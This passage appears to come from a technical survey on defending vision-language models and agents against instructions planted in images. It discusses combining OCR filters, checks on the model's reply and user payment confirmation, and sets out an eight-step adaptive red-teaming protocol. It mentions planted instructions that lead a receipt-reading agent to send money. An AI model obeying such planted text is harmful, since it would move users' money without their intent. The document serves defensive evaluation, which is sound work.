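### Combining defenses that fail differently

If a single defense can't be relied on, a developer can use several. Suppose an OCR filter misses 10% of attacks and a classifier that checks the VLM's reply also misses 10%. The share that gets past both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{filter misses})\times P(\text{reply check misses}\mid\text{filter misses})$$

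If two defenses each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% when their failures are independent, but still 10% when they miss exactly the same attacks.

Two defenses that use the same OCR program tend to miss the same text. Checking the model's reply doesn't depend on OCR, and asking the user to confirm each payment doesn't depend on detecting the planted text. An agent that reads receipts could combine both with an OCR filter. A planted instruction to send money would then succeed only if the filter missed it, the reply looked harmless and the user approved the payment.

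The case for combining defenses is mostly theoretical so far, and the few combinations that have been measured didn't help. Adding *Dyslexify* to blurring brought no gain, and neither did adding text extraction to DefenSee's other modules, probably because the other defenses had already stopped most of the fixed attacks. Zhang and colleagues leave combining Pictionary with other defenses to future work. King and colleagues argue that PP3D would complement TRIDENT, an older system that blocks code from disreputable advertising networks before it can lead to a scam page, but they couldn't run the two together because TRIDENT doesn't work with current browsers.

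Testing each defense separately and multiplying the results would overstate the protection against an adaptive attacker. Even if the two defenses fail independently on old attacks, 10 of every 1,000 attacks get past both, and the attacker can start from those 10. The developer therefore has to test the whole system.

Combining defenses also compounds the losses for legitimate users. If QuISE, with a retention of about 80%, and a guard with a retention of about 94% affect questions independently, their combined retention is about 75%. Limits on what an agent may do are therefore useful additions, since they don't impair reading.

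### A protocol for an adaptive test

A sound test could follow these steps:

1. Write down the goal that counts as a success, what the attacker may change in the image, what the attacker knows and how many attempts are allowed.
2. Fix the complete system, including its thresholds and what it does when a step fails, and give the attacker a full description.
3. Measure the undefended model, then replay known attacks and try attacks tuned to the undefended model. These results are the baselines.
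4. Search against the defended system with more than one automated method and with experienced people. Give every defense in the comparison the same budget and its own search.
5. Aim part of the search at each assumption behind the defense, such as the match between OCR and the model.
6. Count a case as lost if any attempt succeeds, and report the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts as well as at the end.
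7. Run clean reading tasks and harmless requests on exactly the same system, with the same thresholds.
8. After any change to the defense, including retraining, start the search again.

The sixth step shows whether the search ran long enough. If the success rate is still rising at the last attempt, more attempts would probably have found more successful attacks. If it leveled off early, either the defense holds in the remaining cases or the search method couldn't find the attacks that would break it. Running a second search method can help distinguish the two.

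The seventh step prevents a common shortcut, in which a developer sets a strict threshold for the attack test and a lenient one for the reading test, then reports two good results that no single system can achieve at once.

If no attack succeeds in 100 randomly chosen cases, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. That limit applies only to the search the team ran, and an attacker with a better method might succeed more often. A developer who relies on the result should therefore repeat the test as new search methods appear.
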